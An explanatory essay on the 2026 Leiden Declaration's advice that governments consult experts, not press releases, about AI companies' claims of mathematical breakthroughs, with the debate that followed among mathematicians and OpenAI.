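# The Leiden Declaration's advice to governments on AI companies' claims about mathematics

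## What the Leiden Declaration says to governments

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is an eleven-page statement about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematical research. Sixteen mathematicians and scholars from neighbouring fields published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union (IMU), which represents mathematicians worldwide, endorsed it the same day. Most of the text concerns the conduct of mathematicians and their institutions. In a short passage headed "Don't believe the hype", the Declaration advises policymakers to ask experts and not rely on press releases, because technology companies stand to profit from overstating what their products can do.

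The advice followed a series of announcements by AI companies about scores in elite mathematics competitions and about open problems, which are precisely stated questions with no published answer. Shortly before the Declaration came out, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI and its competitors publish such results themselves in blog posts, videos and press releases, which reach the public well before mathematicians have finished their usual checks.

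### How mathematicians come to accept a result

Mathematicians accept a statement when somebody has proved it by deducing it from axioms or from theorems already proved. Checking a million cases by computer is not enough, because the next case may fail. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) says that proofs provide the highest degree of certainty and also show why a conclusion is true. It also says that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand the argument, a condition that bears directly on companies.

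After writing a proof, a mathematician usually posts a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before a journal has checked it. Other specialists then start looking for gaps. The mathematician also sends the paper to a journal for peer review, in which editors ask independent specialists to judge whether it is correct, new and worth publishing. Peer review often takes months and sometimes years. Reviewers sometimes miss errors, so trust in a theorem also comes from people who later study the proof and build on it. Alper and colleagues complain that companies often announce results without any research paper, which leaves specialists with little to examine.

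Formal verification gives a much firmer check on a proof's deductions. A person or an AI system rewrites the proof in a computer language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, mistakes in the deduction are no longer a serious worry. The translation can still go wrong, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" mistakenly admits every odd number, Lean will accept a very short and valid proof of a theorem that isn't about primes, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, noted in *IMU News 137* (2026) that with badly formulated definitions, what a system verifies can differ from what its users think they have proved.

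Even when a result is correct, a company's announcement can go beyond the evidence about whether the result is new, how little human help the system needed, how much the problem matters, or what the success shows about the product's other abilities. Checking a proof in Lean does not test any of these claims. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who did not help write the Declaration, focused mainly on importance. He told Gizmodo, for *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, that AI mathematics start-ups rush out results that are by and large "mostly correct and also not very interesting."

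Companies also publish benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, normally with an answer key, that people use to score and compare AI systems. An open problem has no answer key, so experts or a proof checker must judge the solution. A benchmark score measures how a system did on the benchmark's questions and may not indicate how it would perform elsewhere. Alper and colleagues object when companies use "specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of what they sell.

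### Sixteen authors and eight months

The project began in a Cambridge pub, where Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, realised that they would all be attending the same workshop in the Netherlands. Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven mathematician who later convened the working group, tells this story in the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies*. The workshop, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", took place in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center, a conference venue at Leiden University. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Some had worked in industry or government.

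Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society and one of the sixteen authors, remembers the origin a little differently. In an interview with Hungary's centre for mathematical research, the Rényi Institute (2026), she said the idea came from a workshop group on policy. The participants at first planned a document of at most two pages.

Sixteen people wrote the declaration over eight months of online meetings (Sorger's editorial gives six). Harris wrote on his blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that their relations to AI were "extremely varied", and Portegies wondered at times whether the group should give up on recommendations and merely describe how mathematicians use AI. They decided to publish only once everyone agreed, and Ochigame told Gizmodo that the process "tested everyone's patience." Kra insists that the outcome was a consensus and not a compromise. This agreement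 makes it hard to dismiss the text as the work of one hostile faction. It may also help explain why the passage on hype is so short and general, since all sixteen had to accept every word.

### Endorsements and signatures

Sorger (2026) announced the IMU's endorsement in a circular to the union's member organisations on the day of publication. In his editorial he wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, and he included resistance to exaggerated claims about AI among the recommendations he thought important. The endorsement seems to have come from the union's leadership. Delegates to the General Assembly passed fifteen resolutions in July, and none on the list published by the IMU (2026) is about the Declaration or AI.

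The journal *Nature* endorsed both the Declaration's conclusions and the process behind it in an editorial of 18 June, according to the organisers' own *News* page (2026). The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society also backed the Declaration, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of formalised mathematics for Lean. The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society (EMS) decided against a formal endorsement. In its statement of 5 August, the EMS (2026) called the Declaration a valuable contribution but wanted more attention to the opportunities that AI may create, and noted how quickly the field was changing. It did not object to the advice on hype.

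The number of individual signatures rose quickly and then levelled off. Gizmodo counted more than 130 at the time of publication, and news agency reports that day gave over 150. *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, reported more than 1,500 by 8 June. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reported more than 2,100 on 11 June. An archived copy of the website from 19 June shows 2,616, and by August the total had passed 3,000. The list had 4,443 signatories on 13 November and 4,445 on 24 November, the latest figure available.

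These numbers are weaker evidence of support for the advice to governments than they seem. Anyone can sign after confirming an email address or logging in with an ORCID identifier, a personal number for researchers. The list includes doctoral students, engineers and people from other sciences. The organisers explain in *About this website* that a signatory's affiliation does not commit the institution. Kra told the Rényi Institute that the authors do not expect signatories to agree with every word. Someone who signed out of concern for proper citation may have no settled opinion about press releases and policy.

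### The recommendations to policymakers

The Declaration makes 23 numbered recommendations, of which eleven are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. It asks individuals to disclose their use of AI tools, take responsibility for correctness and credit earlier work. It asks organisations to set publishing rules and insist on peer-reviewed outlets, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. It addresses companies in a few unnumbered paragraphs, which call for collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the standards expected of academic colleagues.

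Three of the four items for policymakers have little to do with judging AI companies' claims. Alper and colleagues ask governments to strengthen the legal protection of authors, whose work AI developers use as training data. They want significantly more public oversight of the AI industry because of its part in military and surveillance programmes and in misinformation that undermines democracy, and because of its environmental costs. They also ask governments to fund computing infrastructure, from basic online collaboration services to machine-learning clusters, so that researchers have an alternative to proprietary technology.

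In its remaining recommendation, on hype, the Leiden Declaration says that the technology industry currently has "a strong commercial incentive" to "overstate the capabilities of their products." It therefore advises policymakers to "consult with experts, including mathematicians" when they form policy, and not to rely on "press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results."

The warning is about products, so it covers anything a company may say about what its systems can do, in mathematics or outside it. Only the second sentence mentions mathematical results, as news from which policymakers might draw the wrong conclusion. This fits the Leiden Declaration's complaint elsewhere about mathematical tasks being used as a stand-in for general reasoning. Portegies told Cursor that companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything, which he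 thinks is exaggerated.

Alper and colleagues also write only that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, which is a weaker claim than that they do. They go further in their list of threats, where they write that publicity on "market timelines" leads in many cases to simplified reporting. They call no particular result false and name no company in the declaration. Ochigame did name OpenAI in the accompanying press release. He said that its unit distance result raised deep worries about closed access, inadequate credit for related ideas, and secrecy about methods and resources, but he did not dispute the disproof itself.

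The phrase "including mathematicians" implies that other experts should be involved too, and the caution about popular reporting applies to journalists as much as to companies. The passage gives no guidance on how to choose the experts, what to do when they disagree, or how to treat those who work for the companies in question. The Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, observed in *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations stay "at the level of principle" and that the specifics remain to be worked out. It ran a series of online panels on the text in autumn 2026, and every session with a listed topic covered recommendations to individual mathematicians rather than the advice to policymakers.

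The Leiden Declaration states that it reflects technology and practice as of May 2026, and the word "currently" also limits its recommendation on hype to that period. On 1 August, two months after publication, OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Kra said in June that she hoped for revisions eventually, but that the group did not expect to make any for at least a year. The authors could not have considered later results, though their advice may well apply to them.

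### The version that reached the newspapers

Most people who heard of the Declaration heard of it through the press, much of which used a report from the French news agency AFP. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, and the Jamaica Observer (2026) both ran it under the headline *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. Leiden University lists several more outlets with similar headlines in *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI*.

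AFP itself chose to emphasise the recommendation about hype. The paragraph on governments in the organisers' press release covers regulation and public alternatives to commercial technology but omits that recommendation, although the release lists "overhyping of results" earlier among the threats to mathematics.

According to AFP, the mathematicians warned governments not to believe the hype about "systems' maths abilities". The agency quoted the phrase about products a few paragraphs later, so an attentive reader could still recover the wider meaning. But it misquoted "commercial products" as "commercial models" and left out the advice to consult experts. Futurism, a technology news site, narrowed the warning further, to AI's ability to solve complex mathematical problems, and described the Declaration as cold water on claims of a revolution in the field. By contrast, the London Mathematical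 Society's summary, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), leaves out the word "hype" but keeps the advice to use experts when assessing claims about AI systems.

The Leiden Declaration warns governments about companies' incentives to exaggerate, so a correct solution to a famous open problem would not refute it. A company with a true result still has reason to overstate its importance, or to let readers infer that the same system is as good at medicine or law. The same solution would have been strong evidence against narrower advice to doubt that AI can do serious mathematics. But the declaration's broader warning is also harder to test, because a single announcement, accurate or inflated, can't show how often companies give in to those incentives.

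## The signatories' argument that commercial incentives lead to overstated claims

The recommendation on hype is two sentences long and gives no grounds beyond the incentive itself. The authors' fuller reasoning is elsewhere in the Leiden Declaration, chiefly in the fourth of the five threats to mathematics that they list and in their section on commercial AI. Several of them have added to it in interviews and essays. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

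1. AI companies compete with one another for money.
2. Mathematical results impress investors and the public, so companies use them as advertising.
3. Companies announce results when the publicity suits them, before specialists can evaluate the work, and keep back much of what specialists would need.
4. News reports then exaggerate what the tool did and neglect the earlier human work.
5. Policymakers who rely on the announcements and the news reports get a false picture of what AI can do.

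The signatories endorsed only the text of the Declaration, which doesn't mention investors. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, speaking for themselves, made the bluntest remarks about money.

### Mathematics as advertising

Harris told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that the main AI laboratories are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract the investment they need to survive. If he is right, claims can become inflated without anyone in the industry intending to deceive. A laboratory that describes its results modestly raises less money than its rivals and may not survive, so after a few years the remaining laboratories are the ones that boast.

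Harris concludes that AI companies choose mathematics for the attention. Solving a famous problem brings prestige, as did the 2024 Nobel Prize that Google DeepMind's chief executive won for AlphaFold, and the prestige attracts investment. In *About that Erdős problem*, on his blog Silicon Reckoner, Harris quotes the writer Cal Newport's remark that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. His Boston Review essay discusses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved when he wrote in June 2026. He is unconvinced by the argument that a proof would have practical value because encryption depends on primes. He says computer calculations had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose.

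This argument by elimination leaves out a motive described in the Leiden Declaration, which Harris co-wrote. The declaration says that the industry uses mathematics to train its models, as well as in public relations campaigns. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a developer can generate an enormous number of problems, let a model attempt them, and use the checker's results as feedback. Developers who do this often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

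Jim Portegies, who convened the authors, gave both motives to the Dutch newspaper NRC, in an answer that Harris translates in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. Portegies called it "clever marketing" to be able to say that a model has solved a mathematical problem, but said that companies care about mathematics mainly because it is so useful for training. A company could therefore have good reason to work on mathematics even if no investor ever heard about it, but it would then have no need to make a video. The wish for publicity is still the more natural explanation of how the company announces the result.

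Ochigame offered more direct evidence. He told Siobhan Roberts of the New York Times that AI companies have repeatedly explained their strategy in pitches to investors. He added that it was "perhaps not a coincidence" that OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on the day news broke of its plans to go public. Simanaitis quotes these remarks in *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 2*.

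The pitches would be good evidence, because anyone who obtained them could see how prominently mathematics features. The timing is much weaker evidence, because two events that fall close together in a busy month may be unrelated. Journalists drew a similar inference about the Declaration itself, which came out two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and many readers probably took it for a response. But Silicon Reckoner reports that the Declaration's authors had been discussing the release date for more than a month, and that none of them knew OpenAI's announcement was coming.

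Financial journalists connect mathematics with share sales. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The financial news service ION Analytics, in *OpenAI's maths achievement could prove pyrrhic victory in battle over IPO narrative*, discussed the result as part of the company's case to investors. But it also judged the result "no signal of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle almost any intellectual task. Evidently, some of the people such results are meant to impress discount them. Showing that mathematics brings in money would require comparing what companies raise with and without such results, or finding investors who say that a theorem changed their minds.

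### Announcing first

The fourth threat the Leiden Declaration describes is that companies announce their work before mathematicians can assess it, and often leave out information needed to evaluate it.

Governments can give specialists more time to check a claim, but that doesn't help if the company never releases the information they need. This lack of disclosure was Ochigame's main complaint about the unit distance result, which he said followed the same pattern as many earlier announcements. According to his remarks in Simanaitis, nobody outside the company could use the model, and the public got "a flashy promotional video" while OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, the human-written prompts, the training data or the computing resources.

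Readers can check the proof without the omitted information, but the prompts would show how far a person had steered the model. The training data might turn out to contain the decisive idea already. The amount of computing would indicate whether anyone else could afford to repeat the work, and a full account of the method could include how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

OpenAI did publish a companion paper with remarks by nine mathematicians, so people outside the company had studied the result before the public heard of it. One of them, Victor Wang, asked whether the people who wrote some earlier papers had expected an AI to use their work to derive headline results. In the passage Silicon Reckoner quotes, he says the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, probably shows it doing so. The commentators therefore seem to have seen at least part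 of how the model reached its answer. Ochigame's "nothing" may be slightly too strong, and the case fits the complaint about secrecy better than the one about haste.

Portegies also gives an example of delay. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods. Portegies told Leila Sloman, for Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors" because so much commercial interest is now involved. Peer review is slow for academics too, but they usually post a preprint at the start. A fair test would compare how long companies and university mathematicians take, over many announcements, to release something that an outsider can check.

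### From the announcement to the minister's desk

The Leiden Declaration complains about the simplified reporting that follows an announcement. It says that "in many cases" reports overemphasise the significance of the automated tool and undervalue the human contributions that made the tool possible, but it gives no examples. Someone could test the claim by comparing a sample of news reports with the mathematics behind each one.

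Such a study would also have to separate what the company wrote from what the newspaper added. Harris, in his column for Columbia University, says that public relations departments amplify the claims and that mass media and some scientific publications repeat them uncritically. If journalists did most of the exaggerating, the companies' incentives would explain less than the argument requires, though the advice not to rely on popular reporting would still be sound.

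Harris also thinks that journalists listen to too few mathematicians. He told AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep treating Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, as the voice of the whole subject. Tao had just appeared in an OpenAI video about how its products could support research. By September, Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog, and he joined 24 other medallists in a statement against the direction the industry was taking. The video alone would have given a government a poor idea of his views four months later. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett connects the medallists' statement with a race among companies to demonstrate their models' capabilities by solving the most prominent open problems.

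Accurate reports can mislead too. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician and one of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof, warned that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed" to have a proof and been wrong. Suppose a company tries its model on a thousand open problems, gets five correct proofs, and announces the five. Every sentence in the announcement may be true, but a reader who never hears about the other 995 attempts will think the model is much more reliable than it is. This may be the most likely way for commercial pressure to distort the picture, since a company only has to publicize its successes, as advertisers normally do.

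The final step of the argument, that the reports influence government, has the least support. The Leiden Declaration offers only its advice to policymakers and a warning that oversimplification "risks influencing public opinion". It names no official who has believed a false claim about mathematics and no policy that resulted. Showing that this happens would require a decision in which officials relied on a company's claim, and some reason to think they would have decided differently with better information.

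### Five ways to overstate a result

A claim about a mathematical result can go beyond the evidence in five ways, and a company can be careful about some of them but not others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Count | The company overstates | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | how certain it is that the proof works | A company announces a proof, and a specialist finds a missing case a week later. |
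| Novelty | how new the result or its main idea is | A company announces the first solution to a problem that somebody solved in 1987. |
| Human help | how much the system did alone | A company calls a proof fully autonomous, although its staff suggested the decisive step. |
| Importance | how much the result matters to mathematics | A company calls a result historic, although it answers a minor question that few people had tried. |
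| Generality | what the result shows about other abilities | A company says that a model which proved a theorem about networks is ready to review contracts. |

The Leiden Declaration expresses considerable concern about correctness, but its criticism of companies' announcements is mostly about other matters. The first threat it lists is that AI tools produce plausible arguments with errors that are hard to find. Journal editors have to deal with these errors whoever submits the paper, and the problem would exist even if companies issued no press releases.

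Leiden University's (2026) announcement of the Declaration treats novelty as a matter of credit, asking how anyone can tell whether an AI proof is genuinely new or a clever reworking of existing work without proper attribution. Given Wang's remark about the earlier papers, the same question applies to the unit distance result. Using earlier work doesn't make a proof unoriginal, since nearly all mathematicians do it, but a company overstates novelty if it leaves readers thinking that the model started from nothing.

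Harris's strongest criticism concerns the human help behind AI results. In Boston Review he discusses First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians designed to test AI. The organisers criticised the submissions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a lack of transparency and for "undisclosed human guidance". Harris also doubts the autonomy of Aletheia, a DeepMind project that proved a theorem in algebraic geometry in March 2026. The paper that introduced Aletheia had 28 authors, about a quarter of them mathematicians, and confidentiality agreements cover details of the training. Harris asks how much of the system's independence came from people whose work is hidden. That is a fair question, but the number of authors doesn't answer it, because a system that took many people to build might still need no help with a particular theorem.

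Harris makes a similar complaint about the importance given to results. He thinks the Aletheia theorem was arguably of more intrinsic interest than the unit distance result, which the international media treated as a world-historical breakthrough. He attributes the difference in coverage to OpenAI's publicity and to the name of Paul Erdős, which he says worked like a brand. Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician, posed the unit distance problem. Other specialists could reasonably rank the two results the other way. Scientific American reports a related worry among the authors that companies may pick questions that show off their models but have little impact on mathematics.

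The Declaration gives the most attention to overstated claims about how general AI systems' abilities are, which are also the claims that matter most to a government with no interest in mathematics itself. It discusses them in both the fourth threat and the section on commercial AI. Portegies complained to Cursor that companies treat skill at mathematics as skill at everything. He added that they like to suggest that AGI is just around the corner, which he thinks creates "misplaced confidence". He said in June that AI systems were very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another but had much more difficulty developing new theories, and that their limitations were even greater outside mathematics.

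However, he told NRC that an AI system's general reasoning improves as it gets better at mathematics, which he described as a fact. The two views are compatible, since training on mathematics may improve a model's reasoning elsewhere without making it good at everything. If so, a mathematical success is some evidence of wider ability, and the companies' mistake is to overstate that evidence. The Leiden Declaration is more sceptical and calls the link an "assumption". Experiments are needed to determine how far the skill transfers.

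Harris takes a stricter line in Boston Review, where he criticizes an argument he has heard from other mathematicians. The argument is that people said AI could never master Go, AI mastered it, and mathematics is also a kind of game, so AI will "solve" mathematics. Harris points out that a fact about one game implies nothing about another. The same objection applies to an argument from mathematics to law or medicine. But it shows only that the conclusion isn't certain, because success at one task can make success at a related task more likely, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Three months after the essay was published, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

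### How much an incentive proves

The five steps do not show that any particular claim is false. People with something to sell often tell the truth, and a company that has solved a famous problem has good reason to publicize it. Dismissing a claim merely because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy called the circumstantial ad hominem.

The incentive does make an announcement weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's model has some ability. If companies would announce the ability nine times in ten when their model has it and one time in ten when it doesn't, the official should be 90% confident after reading the announcement. If the hope of investment raises that one time in ten to six, the official should be only 60% confident. If companies would make the announcement equally often in both cases, the official should stay at 50%. The announcement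 would count against the ability only if companies made it more often when their model lacked the ability than when it had it, which nobody suggests.

These figures are made up, and the argument lacks real ones. To estimate them, somebody would have to collect many announcements, including the dull and modest ones as well as those that caused a scandal, and check each on all five counts. It would also help to know whether companies exaggerate more when they are raising money, and whether they exaggerate more than university researchers who use the same models. Without such comparisons, a list of inflated claims can't show that commercial incentives caused the inflation, because academics and journalists exaggerate too.

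A reader can set the company's motives aside wherever independent evidence is available. Once a proof is public, specialists can judge whether it is correct, whether it is new and how much it matters. To check how much humans helped, outsiders need the company's prompts and records of failed attempts, and without them they have to rely on the company's account. Mathematicians also have no special insight into whether a model that proves theorems can do other work, such as assessing benefit claims or planning a hospital's staffing. Governments can find that out only by testing the model on that work.

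## Three replies to the argument

People who have replied to the signatories mostly accept that AI companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but disagree about what this implies. Some mathematicians think specialists expose exaggerated claims fast enough to limit the damage. OpenAI stands by its results, and many outside experts agree that they are real. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners also accepted that AI's mathematical abilities are real, but objected to how companies use them.

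### Specialists correct exaggerated claims

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, attended the Leiden workshop but didn't sign the Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, posted on his blog on 26 July 2026, he said he was glad the Declaration existed and had no concrete disagreement with it, but felt unsure about several of its confident assertions. He agreed that the fourth of its five threats, publicity that comes before evaluation, can be a problem. But he thought it less serious than some of the others, because when results are exaggerated there is "no shortage of people publicly (and rightly) pointing that out."

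A test came within days, when OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its Astra model on 1 August. It claimed in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." Some specialists who read the paper, which ran to nearly 250 pages, objected within a week. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two of their complaints. In a result on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a central argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and he accused OpenAI of misconduct. Another result settled an old question about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016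 and 2019, so people had been making progress.

OpenAI changed the wording and now describes each problem only as long-standing. The episode supports Gowers's expectation, but it also supports the signatories. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, and blamed the false impression on a "big PR machine" whose aim is to sound as impressive as possible. If he is right, the people who wrote the mathematics were more careful than the people who advertised it, as one would expect if commercial incentives distort announcements.

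No journal was involved in this correction, which fits another of Gowers's disagreements with the Declaration. He rejects its demand for peer-reviewed outlets because mathematicians already learn of almost all new work from preprints, and journals add only a little prestige. If a flood of AI-assisted papers made the journal system unsustainable, he would count that as a benefit. He doesn't want a free-for-all, and he thinks mathematicians will need newer ways to organise and preserve what they know. He also worries less than the signatories about undetected errors. The best models make fewer mistakes than they did in 2025, and he had just used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to translate a complicated paper into Lean without knowing any Lean.

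The Leiden Declaration mentions "community scrutiny" alongside peer review, so the two sides are closer than they look. For an official, the August case supports Gowers's position. "Not yet peer reviewed" would have been true of both the correct theorems and the false sentence about a decade without progress, but a phone call to a group theorist would have shown which was which.

Public correction works better for overstated novelty than for overstated importance. People whose ideas a company failed to credit usually notice and have good reason to speak up. Importance is harder to correct, and Gowers himself is uneasy about the Declaration's phrase "proper evaluation", because two mathematicians can disagree about the significance of a piece of work without either being clearly wrong. An official who asks about importance will therefore get opinions, which may conflict.

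Outsiders are least able to check claims that depend on what happened inside the company. OpenAI released another large batch of results on 6 October, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained the next day that the company had described its procedure too vaguely for anyone to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, pointed out that readers knew nothing about the failure rate, the training or whether the system had found its proofs in one attempt. He concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality at all.

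The October release also suggests that specialists may not be able to keep up. It contained more than 350 findings, some of which had to be corrected or withdrawn within days, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), a report reprinted from the New York Times. The quick withdrawals suggest that checking still worked. But specialists do most of this checking unpaid, and a company can produce papers much faster than specialists can read them. It is also hard to tell how many exaggerations they miss, since those go uncorrected.

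Harris shares some of Gowers's confidence. He writes on Silicon Reckoner that he has published more than his fair share of mistakes without wrecking mathematics, so he shouldn't lose faith in the community's ability to correct itself. That ability protects mathematicians, who read one another's objections, but it may do little for a minister's adviser who saw the first headline. OpenAI's post about the October release had drawn 15.2 million views when Marcus copied it. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on groups, explained the August result on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, where few officials are likely to look.

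Gowers disagrees with the signatories on the factual question of whether corrections come quickly enough, and reach enough people, to prevent serious harm. He was discussing harm to mathematics and raised no objection to the advice to governments. Even if he is right, an official benefits from a correction only by reading or asking the specialists who made it, which is what the Declaration recommends. So although his reply is a good reason to worry less about hype, it doesn't justify governments relying on press releases.

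### The results are real

OpenAI answered the Declaration directly in its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company expresses "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including the Declaration's signers, and accepts that a technology company can't settle such questions alone. It defends its practice on credit and correctness, but does not respond to the charge that the industry overstates what its products can do.

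The Leiden Declaration calls for credit to stay with humans. OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. Gowers agrees with OpenAI about the unit distance problem. He writes that people explained the disproof wonderfully and that the model used difficult mathematics by human authors, but that no person should get credit for the solution itself. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, doubts that any rule will preserve the old system, because AI proofs will probably multiply faster than human ones and dilute the credit people receive.

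On correctness, OpenAI says that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, that the model formalised each argument in Lean, and that the company takes responsibility for the results. It published a narration of the model's thinking for each solution and estimated that finding all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at its commercial rates. This is much more information than Ochigame said the public received in May. But OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection" and doesn't say how many problems the model tried. The $2,000 covers the ten successes, so readers can't use it to work out what a typical attempt costs or how often one succeeds.

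Independent mathematicians have made a better case for the companies than the companies have. The Canadian Mathematical Society's magazine discussed the unit distance result in September. *After Leiden* (2026), which expresses both admiration and alarm, says the result "is real" and recalls that Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the result, including one that disproves a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Such papers are some of the best available evidence that a result is important, because their authors chose to spend their own time on its consequences.

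Praise for the later batches was at least as strong. *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, in The Next Web, reports that Gowers called the August results "extraordinarily impressive". He had not necessarily expected to see one of them, a result in Ramsey theory, in his lifetime. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the New York Times that a human who proved it would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked."

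These judgements matter because they come from the kind of people the Declaration tells governments to consult. They also show how quickly a fair qualification can go out of date. In August Gowers observed that the most celebrated AI results were almost all counterexamples, single examples that refute a general claim, but added that models could prove difficult statements too. An official who remembered only the first point would have been badly prepared for October. Gowers had described the pattern in his July post, where he wrote that mathematicians say a system can do one thing but not another, and the companies then feel challenged to do the other.

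A good record can outweigh suspicion about motives. Suppose specialists check a company's last 20 announcements of proofs and find 19 of them correct. An official can then be about 95% confident that the next proof is correct, even if the company badly needs investors. But this record would be very weak evidence that the company describes human help honestly or that its model can manage a hospital. *After Leiden* makes a similar distinction about the May result. The model found the construction, but people verified it, simplified it and traced its ideas to earlier work that the model hadn't credited.

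In an exchange about how AI laboratories behave, Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner that the experience of mathematicians who work there isn't particularly relevant, and that one should look at what executives tell investors through the media. He gave the example of a CNBC interview with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Both sides could be right, because a company's researchers may write scrupulous papers while its executives make extravagant predictions. Anyone who tries to measure how often companies exaggerate will have to decide whether to count papers, press releases or interviews, and may get a different answer for each.

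Some mathematicians now worry that talk of hype will make governments complacent. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger AI may pose to humanity's existence. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, notes in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that people often ask whether such warnings are "just hype from the AI companies". He answers that he and his colleagues can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of development is very worrying. Fellows who had worked with the AI industry, such as Terence Tao, were not eligible to sign, so the letter is hard to dismiss as marketing.

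The Fellows can vouch for what AI does in mathematics. To conclude that AI endangers humanity, they also need to assume that progress in mathematics is accompanied by progress in other abilities, or rely on other evidence. A company that advertises a theorem as proof of general intelligence needs a similar assumption. The signatories therefore have two factual disputes with people who defend the results, over how often companies' claims hold up in every respect and over how much a mathematical success shows about anything else.

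### Real abilities, harmful uses

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement. Tao posted the text with a short introduction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He said the statement grew out of a week of discussions, and regretted that the signatories, unlike the Declaration's authors, hadn't had time to consult widely. The statement drew more than 7,200 signatures in five days.

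The medallists accept that models have improved so much in recent months that "they can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics." They object to companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks, which they think harms both the science and the people who practise it. They don't accuse companies of exaggerating what the models can do.

They reason that mathematicians valued famous problems because a human solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook, and some of the ideas eventually became tools for everyone. Solving problems was thus a "tool and proxy" for understanding. If a machine produces answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians may get the answers without the understanding. Students may lose something too,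 because supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills.

This complaint has almost nothing to do with overstatement. If a company announced a hundred correct proofs, credited every predecessor, and made no claims about its model's other abilities, the advice about hype would hardly apply to it. The medallists would still object if it had solved the problems merely to demonstrate its product. A company that boasted about a model too weak to solve anything important would be a clear case of hype, but it would do little of the damage the medallists fear.

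The Leiden Declaration and the medallists both object to companies using mathematical problems as a measure of AI. The Declaration warns that the public may mistake skill at particular tasks for general reasoning, while the medallists worry about what the race to solve problems does to mathematics.

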